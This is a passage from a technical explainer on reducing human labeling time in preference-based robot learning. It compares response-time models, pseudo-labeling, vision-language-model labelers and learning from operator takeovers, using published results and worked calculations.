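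Response times could show it, since the minority would answer about twice as fast. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) prove that a program can use these times to recover the average preference, even if every labeler is anonymous and answers only once. On simulated data and the same kind of payment choices from real people, their method did about as well as one that was given a in advance. A method based on choices alone stopped improving while its estimate was still biased.

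The main proof assumes that everyone has the same a, which wasn't true of the people in the food study. The method also relies mostly on the fastest answers to estimate a, because cautious people in the model almost never answer very quickly. In a long labeling session, some of the fastest answers will come from people who have stopped watching. The program could treat these answers as evidence that everyone needs little time to decide.

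The average is a sensible target for a robot in a shared corridor, which has to settle on one way of passing people, but not for a robot that works for one user.

### Why robot clips are harder to time

None of these studies timed people as they watched robot clips. Most of the real response times came from choices about food or money, where people can take in both options almost at once. With a robot, response time also depends on how long the clips are and when something important happens in them.

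Even a fixed delay distorts the ratio. In the earlier table, the preference was ten times as strong for the clearly different pair as for the nearly equal one, but it looks only 5.2 times as strong if the program doesn't subtract 8 seconds of viewing from each response time. Li and colleagues found that ignoring the delay before people start to decide made little difference to their results, but that delay averaged only about 0.4 seconds for the snacks and 0.7 seconds for the gambles.

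Subtracting the length of the clips doesn't fully solve the problem, because people decide while they watch. If the robot drops a can in the first second of a clip, a labeler can react seven seconds sooner than if it drops the can in the last second, so the program would treat the early drop as a much worse fault.

De Heuvel and colleagues disabled the answer buttons until both clips had finished, which makes viewing time equal for every pair of the same length. But people will already have decided about most clear pairs by then, so the time they take to answer after the clips end mainly measures how fast they can click. That time might still distinguish clear pairs from those that people are unsure about. Static images of routes, like the ones in *CRED*, seem a better starting point for using response times, because both options are visible from the beginning.

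Fatigue can mislead the program too, because faster answers may reflect either practice or disengagement. *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025) notes that the basic drift-diffusion model can't account for changes in speed or caution over a session. Suppose a tired labeler becomes less careful, so that a falls from 1 to 0.7, while the reward difference between the clips stays at 1:

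| | Careful (a = 1) | Less careful (a = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for the worse clip | 12% | 20% |
| Mean time to decide | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Strength estimated from choice and time (m/a) | 1 | 1.43 |

The labeler makes more mistakes, yet the program's estimate of their preference strength rises by 43%, whereas an estimate based only on their choices would fall. Comparing the two estimates at the start and end of a session could therefore help a lab detect carelessness, if it has enough repeated pairs.

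Fast mistakes are another risk. In the basic model, wrong answers to a given pair take as long as right ones on average. But Echenique, Fallah and Jordan point out that in some experiments with difficult tasks, people's errors are faster than their correct answers. The program would then count some of these errors as the strongest preferences. Li and colleagues also warn that response times may be unreliable when online workers' attention varies, and suggest that eye tracking could help filter out bad responses.

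A lab can check whether its response times are useful before relying on them. It could group the answers by labeler, clip length and part of the session, and see whether people repeat their fast answers more consistently than their slow ones. It could also copy a test from ResponseRank, which shuffles the times and trains the reward model again. If the real times work no better than the shuffled ones, the lab should ignore response times.

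### Getting more from the robot's own data

The other way to save labels is to make better use of the data around them. PEBBLE, a method Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, does this in two ways.

The first is unsupervised pre-training, which takes place before anyone answers a question. An untrained robot mostly twitches or falls over, so early clips look much alike and the robot learns little from comparisons between them. PEBBLE rewards the robot for reaching positions and speeds unlike those it has already experienced. The robot learns to move in many different ways, so people's first comparisons show more varied behaviour.

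The second is relabeling, which updates the predicted rewards and leaves people's answers unchanged. The program stores the robot's past movements with the reward it predicted for each one, and recalculates all of these rewards when new labels change the reward model. If a labeler starts to reject clips with collisions, for example, the program lowers its scores for every earlier collision it can recognise. The robot can then learn from its old experience instead of repeating it. This mainly saves robot time, but it also lets each new label affect the rewards for everything the robot has done so far.

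Most PEBBLE experiments used simulated labelers. In a smaller demonstration, people used 50 comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, while Christiano and colleagues had used 900 for theirs. At 4 seconds each, 50 comparisons take about 3 minutes and 900 take an hour. These figures are only roughly comparable, because the two projects also used different learning algorithms and nobody measured whether the backflips were equally good.

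### Labels that the program makes itself

SURF, which Jongjin Park, Younggyo Seo and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds two techniques to this approach. One is pseudo-labeling, in which the program uses its reward model to predict the answers to pairs that nobody has labeled. If the model's confidence in a prediction is high enough, the program adds the pair and the predicted answer to the training data.

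Pseudo-labels take little human time, but the program can't learn from them what people want in situations the human labels don't cover. With a threshold of 99%, for example, the program would use only pairs with a predicted reward difference of at least 4.6. A person's answer about such a pair would provide at most 0.08 bits of information if the prediction is well calibrated. Pseudo-labels mainly make the reward model more consistent across similar clips.

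The reward model's own labels can also reinforce mistakes. If tired labelers have missed collisions on fast runs, the model may confidently label thousands of other fast runs as better. Random errors are less of a problem because they tend to make the model less confident, so fewer of its predictions pass the confidence threshold.

SURF also cuts shorter clips out of the ones people compared and gives them the same label. A clip of 60 steps contains 11 sections of 50 steps, so one labeled pair can produce 121 training pairs. These pairs all repeat the same answer, but they teach the model that small changes in timing shouldn't matter. This works well for a steady movement such as walking. It is riskier when the label depends on a single moment, such as a collision, because the cut can remove that moment.

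The main tests of SURF used simulated labelers, which detect every collision, wherever it occurs in a clip. These tests therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the original labels come from people who all tend to miss the same things.

### Starting from earlier tasks

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2023), Donald Joseph Hejna III and Dorsa Sadigh trained a reward model on comparisons from many earlier tasks so that it could quickly adapt to a new one. They used meta-learning to look for a good starting point for the model. For each earlier task, the program adjusts the model with a few labels and tests it on other labels from the same task. It then changes the starting point so that the next adjustment will work better.

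Hejna and Sadigh report that this reduced the number of new labels by a factor of 20 on a set of simulated tasks with a robot arm. They also used it on a physical Franka Panda arm and trained robot policies with answers from real users. The saving depends on how much the new task resembles the earlier ones. Experience with opening drawers may help a robot learn to open a door but probably not to carry coffee past someone.

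The figure also excludes the earlier labels. These take almost no human effort if a simulator can produce them from known reward functions. If people have to provide them, the method saves effort only after enough new tasks. Suppose a company collects 700 labels for each of ten tasks, or 7,000 in total, and each later task then needs 35 labels instead of 700. The company would need 11 later tasks to save any labels overall.

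*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) applies a similar idea to people instead of tasks. It trains a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, on the choices of many people. The transformer can then predict a new person's preferences by reading a few of that person's answers as examples, without any further training.

They prove that a simplified version of this program can fail to learn an unfamiliar person's preferences from choices alone, however many examples it sees. Adding response times solves the problem in theory, if the program can average over many people with the same preferences. They then tested a full-sized transformer on the choices and times of the 42 people in the food study. The table shows how often it correctly predicted the choices of people unlike those in its training data:

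| Examples from the new people | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Eight examples with response times worked better than 16 without them, which suggests that response times could halve the number of questions a new user has to answer. But even the best result is modest, since guessing would be right half the time, and the test involved only a small group of new people. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably in practice.

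These low numbers don't represent robot learning as a whole. In 2025, Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on three simulated robots and a driving task, using 5,000 simulated comparisons per task, which would take a person more than five and a half hours at 4 seconds each. The program also received the exact difference in reward as its measure of strength, which timing a person's answers could not provide. The robots generally did better than those trained with the ordinary method, but many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

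When a method needs few labels, each mistake matters more. If a labeler makes random errors on 12% of comparisons, the chance of getting ten correct answers in a row is 28%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer, as in the earlier tournament example, would help but would increase the number of questions from ten to 30.

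## Getting preferences without asking for a comparison

Every method so far requires extra work from people, who must compare clips, write remarks or demonstrate the task. Two other approaches try to avoid this, though both still take human time. In one, a vision-language model (an AI model that processes images and text together) compares the clips. In the other, a person supervising the robot takes over when it goes wrong, and the program treats this as a preference for what the person did.

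### Letting a model compare images

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained simulated robots without any human labels. A person writes a short description of the goal, such as bringing a cube as close as possible to a hole. The program then repeats four steps:

1. The robot practises, and the program stores images of the results.
2. The program picks two images at random and asks the model to describe how well each one meets the goal.
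3. It sends this description back to the model and asks for a label: first image, second image or no clear difference.
4. It discards the pairs with no clear difference, fits the reward model to the rest and continues training the robot.

Asking for a description before the label worked better than asking for the label directly on three of the four tasks tested.

The seven tasks ranged from balancing a pole to folding a cloth. On all except cloth folding, robots trained on the model's labels did at least as well as robots trained on labels from the benchmark's own reward. Robots did better with the model's labels when sweeping a cube into a hole, perhaps because the benchmark also rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

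Wang and colleagues also asked the model to score single images from 0 to 1, which worked less well than comparisons on every task. But *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that ratings are the more effective and efficient way to use vision-language models, and its tests include physical robots. It isn't settled which method works better.

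### What the models get wrong

The models made most of their mistakes on images that showed similar progress, much as people would. On every task, they gave more correct labels than incorrect ones. But Wang and colleagues measured correctness against the benchmark's reward, so these results don't show how often the models would agree with people.

Single images also leave out most of what people care about in a movement, such as its speed or a brief collision. For the three robot-arm tasks, the researchers made the arm invisible so that the model would focus on the object. The labels could show whether a drawer was open, but not how roughly the arm had opened it.

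The cloth task needed a different model because the first one performed poorly. Both models are now well out of date, so their error rates are weak evidence of how current models would perform. But a lab would still have to check any new model on the lab's own task.

More recent work gives models whole videos or several frames, and some problems remain:

- **Contact:** In *ROOT* (2026), three models score how simulated legged robots move, using videos from three angles and facts from the simulator. The paper reads these scores alongside physical measurements, because a movement can look right even when the pattern of contact is wrong. People also compared pairs of videos for three of the behaviours.
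- **Overconfidence:** *DAPPER* (2025) reports that models are often too confident when they choose between clips. Its instructions therefore let the model answer that it is uncertain.
- **Disagreement:** *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) had three models rate the same robot videos. Even the two it selected for their higher agreement agreed only moderately.

Some precautions used with human labelers also apply to models. *R2S-Eval* (2026), which uses a model to rank robot policies, randomly assigns the two videos to positions A and B, but it forces a choice even when they are nearly tied.

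A lab can audit a model by asking people to label some of the same pairs. If the model and the people agree about 80% of the time, estimating that rate to within 5 percentage points takes around 250 pairs, or 50 minutes at 12 seconds each. Some of the disagreement may come from human error. A labeler who is wrong 12% of the time would agree with even a perfect model on only 88% of pairs. The audit should also include enough pairs with rare but serious faults, because a model that misses every brief collision could still score well if only a few clips contain one.

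Changing how the reward model learns can reduce the harm from random labeling mistakes. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites earlier research in which a training rule called mean absolute error coped better with unreliable labels. If the reward model gives a label a probability of p, the label's influence on the predicted difference in reward is 1 − p under the usual rule and p(1 − p) under mean absolute error. A label with a p of 0.1% therefore has an influence of 0.999 under the usual rule but only about 0.001 under mean absolute error. This protects the reward model from isolated labeling errors, but it also makes the model's own confident mistakes harder to correct.

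### Sending only the uncertain pairs to a person

Another option is to let a model label most pairs and ask a person about the rest. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) does this with a smaller kind of model that scores how closely an image matches the task description but can't answer questions in words. The program adds up the scores for the 50 images in each clip and labels the clip with the higher total as the preferred one.

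These labels are fast but unreliable, and robots trained on them alone mostly failed. The program therefore checks each label against the current reward model:

- If the reward model broadly agrees with the label, the program keeps it.
- If the reward model gives the label less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, the program reverses it.
- If the result falls in between, the pair may go to a person, depending on how many human answers the budget allows.

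The human answers also help the smaller model adapt to the task. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, extended the method, now called ROVED, to eight simulated robot-arm tasks. They compared it with PEBBLE, which uses none of the model's labels:

| Test | Fewer answers than PEBBLE for similar success |
|---|---|
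| 2025 version, five tasks | 50% (1,000 instead of 2,000) |
| 2025 version, after training on a related task | 75% (500 instead of 2,000) |
| ROVED, most tasks | 50% |
| ROVED, opening a drawer | 80% |
| ROVED, after training on a related task | 75% to 90% (at best 2,500 instead of 25,000) |

The savings after training on a related task don't count the answers that the earlier task needed.

It's also doubtful that people gave these answers. The 2025 paper calls them human feedback, but its main comparison alone would have taken 100,000 answers across all training runs, or 111 hours at 4 seconds each. The 2026 paper calls the source an "oracle", which could be a person or a larger model. The results most likely come from simulated labelers, which take no longer to judge a hard pair than an easy one.

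Real people would probably save less time than the table suggests, because the program handles the clear pairs itself and leaves people the doubtful ones. At 4 seconds each, 2,000 answers take 2 hours and 13 minutes. If the remaining 1,000 take 6 seconds each, they take 1 hour and 40 minutes, so halving the number of answers would save only a quarter of the time.

The selection can also hide mistakes. If the smaller model and the reward model both miss a collision, their labels match and nobody checks the pair. Reversing labels adds to the risk because a confident error in the reward model can replace a correct label, a problem similar to that with SURF's pseudo-labels. In both papers, sending random pairs to the oracle worked less well than sending uncertain ones but still gave reasonable results. A project could therefore reserve part of its budget for random pairs to catch some of the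 models' shared mistakes.

### Treating a takeover as a preference

When a physical robot learns by trial and error, a person often watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. The HIL-SERL method adds the person's actions to the robot's training data. Newer methods also treat each takeover as a comparison between the person's action and the one the robot would have taken in the same situation, so the person doesn't have to answer a question.

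Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, store such a pair at every step of a takeover. Training pulls the robot's action towards the person's and away from the rejected one. The strength of the pull depends on a weight, which the program learns from this target:

target weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Q_person − Q_robot)))

Q is the program's estimate of how much reward will follow an action. If Q is 0.8 for the person's action and 0.3 for the robot's current choice, the target for the weight is 0.62. As the robot improves, the gap between the two estimates shrinks and so does the weight. Where nobody has taken over, training pushes the weight towards zero.

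Success earns one point, so the two estimates should rarely differ by more than one. That keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73, so a takeover still has some influence after the robot has found a better action.

Mo and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with a physical robot arm. The table shows how often each robot succeeded without help after training:

| Method | Use of takeovers | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
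|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copies them | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Adds them to the training data | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| SiLRI | Keeps the robot close to a policy that imitates them | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HACO | Learns values from them, without a task reward | 0% | 6% | 4% |
| PVP (modified) | Uses the comparisons to adjust its value estimates | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| OHP-RL | Uses the comparisons to adjust the robot's actions directly | 100% | 70% | 68% |

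OHP-RL was clearly better at pushing the ball. Its lead over SiLRI with the sandbag was tiny, and would be a single attempt if each robot had 50.

In another test, more relevant to tired or inexperienced operators, people only moved the robot away from danger and did not guide it back to a good path. Success with the sandbag fell from 66% to 30% for SiLRI, but only from 68% to 52% for OHP-RL. Takeovers may therefore be useful even when people don't correct the robot precisely.

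The takeovers weren't enough by themselves. When Mo and colleagues removed the part of training that uses the task reward, success on the bell task fell from 100% to 34%. A lab still needs a way to recognise success, and this study used a trained image classifier.

### Finding the mistake before the takeover

When a takeover rescues an attempt that was going badly, ordinary training gives some of the credit for the success to the mistakes that made the takeover necessary. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to correct this with a method called PACT.

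PACT first learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along a task is. It then looks for a drop in estimated progress before each takeover and marks that stretch as a likely mistake. It makes a preference pair from only the first step of each takeover, so a long takeover counts only once. If the program wrongly values the robot's action above the person's, it lowers the values of the marked actions, by the full difference for the last one and by less for earlier ones. If those values are 0.7 and 0.5, the last marked action loses 0.2 and the first loses only 0.01. The pair also trains the robot directly to act more like the person.

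Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a physical arm. The last column is an estimate that multiplies the run time by the share of robot steps under human control:

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL / PACT | Run time in minutes, HIL-SERL / PACT | Minutes of human control, HIL-SERL / PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85% / 95% | 23 / 21 | 10 / 4 |
| Insert a block | 73% / 90% | 52 / 30 | 23 / 10 |
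| Pick up a banana | 67% / 95% | 75 / 47 | 27 / 12 |
| Put an eggplant on a plate | 55% / 70% | 111 / 95 | 61 / 35 |
| Move a part between pegs | 10% / 62.5% | 143 / 122 | 80 / 58 |
| Average | 58% / 82.5% | 81 / 63 | 40 / 24 |

The average success rate rose by 24.5 percentage points, although much of this came from the last task. The average gain across the other four was 17.5 points. The time under human control fell by about 41%, but the run time fell by only 22%. The 22% figure is the better guide to the human time saved, because an operator who has to stay ready to take over can't do much else when not in control.

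PACT also appears to overcorrect. In the marked stretches, HIL-SERL overestimated the value of the robot's actions by about 0.06 on average, while PACT underestimated it by about 0.10. Robots trained with PACT still did better, perhaps because undervaluing a mistake does less harm than rewarding it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that repetitive movements can mislead the progress estimate, which would make the program penalise the wrong actions.

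### When the person takes over late

People sometimes react late because they may be distracted or waiting to see whether the robot recovers. If a driver takes over just before a car hits a tree, the car learns how to avoid the tree but not how to stay on the road.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of takeover timing on a simulated humanoid robot, with a program in place of the supervisor. Learning from data sets of equal size, the robot earned an average reward of 4,165 when takeovers came early, 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones.

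In Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), the supervisor rates how late each takeover was. A rating of 1 means a minor mistake, 2 a serious one that would soon cause a crash, 3 an emergency and 4 a takeover that came too late. The supervisor can give these ratings after all the driving is finished. LfDI uses them to create comparisons, assuming that a stretch of driving that led to a takeover was worse than one that didn't, as long as the supervisor was no more tolerant during the stretch without one. It then fits a cost function to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry model.

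Human supervisors tested the method in three driving simulations. The table shows the share of runs that ended early, through a crash or by driving where the car shouldn't:

| Simulation | Takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | Takeovers and ordinary comparisons | Takeovers and delay ratings (LfDI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 83% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 32% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 46% | 40% |

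The ratings were useful. On the highway, 34% of runs ended early when the program used the delay supervisors reported, compared with 58% when it used the target delay it had given them.

These ratings might also help detect fatigue, since a tired supervisor would probably react later. This effect can't be seen clearly in Zhu and colleagues' data, because they asked supervisors to tolerate larger mistakes as the car improved. A lab that kept its instructions the same could check whether the ratings rise over a session.

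### Where the human time goes

None of these takeover studies measures total human minutes against a comparison-based method. Zhu and colleagues come closest. They matched the number of comparisons to the number of takeovers, collecting 2,200 for the highway, 800 for the roundabout and 1,000 for the intersection. But the people who answered the comparisons also had to supply the takeovers, so the comparisons were extra work. At 4 seconds each, those for the highway would have added almost two and a half hours. Delay ratings probably take less time, because the supervisor has already seen what happened. On the highway, the ratings therefore seem to have been a better use of people's time, though the study didn't time either method.

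Without a direct test, the two approaches can only be compared roughly. In the 63 minutes that an average PACT run took, a person could answer about 945 comparisons at 4 seconds each, or 315 at 12 seconds. Christiano and colleagues used 700 for each simulated robot task. The two approaches could take similar amounts of human time, but the tasks are too different to tell which needs less. The PACT figure also leaves out the time spent recording 20 demonstrations per task.

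Supervision is also less flexible than answering comparisons, which several people can split up, pause and finish the next day. A supervisor has to watch one robot in real time, and a lapse in attention can damage the robot. But if safety already requires someone to watch, getting preferences from takeovers takes almost no extra time.

With a vision-language model, the human work moves to the beginning and end of the project, when someone has to describe the task, choose a model and audit its labels. This could take an hour or two and depends little on how many labels the model produces. The model isn't always faster than a person, though. Ghosh and colleagues report that a large model took about 5 seconds per query, so 20,000 queries would take almost 28 hours if the program sent them one at a time.

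### When only the user can answer

A model can judge whether a drawer is open because nearly everyone would agree on the answer, but it can't tell from images how close a particular person wants a robot to come. Users can state some preferences in words, and *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion* (2026) tests whether models can then pick the path that fits an instruction about distance from objects or path style. However, "not too close" and "slow" are both open to interpretation, and a user may not know the right distance until they have seen the robot move.

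Takeovers have a similar limit, because they record the preferences of whoever holds the controls. A technician who corrects a feeding robot teaches it the technician's idea of a comfortable speed. The person being fed may be unable to take over. Operators in the OHP-RL and PACT studies steered with a hand-held 3D mouse, and someone with paralysis might find it easier to answer a comparison question.

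There is also less time to save when a single user teaches a small reward model. Even at 44 seconds each, ten comparisons take about 7 minutes, and auditing a model's labels would take longer. Models and takeovers seem more useful for teaching skills that all users want, such as carrying a cup without spilling it. The user would then only have to answer questions about taste.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* uses a separate score for each quality, so people can change the balance between qualities by setting different target scores, without retraining the robot. A team could provide the hundreds of labels about speed and care, and the user would only have to choose how much of each they want.
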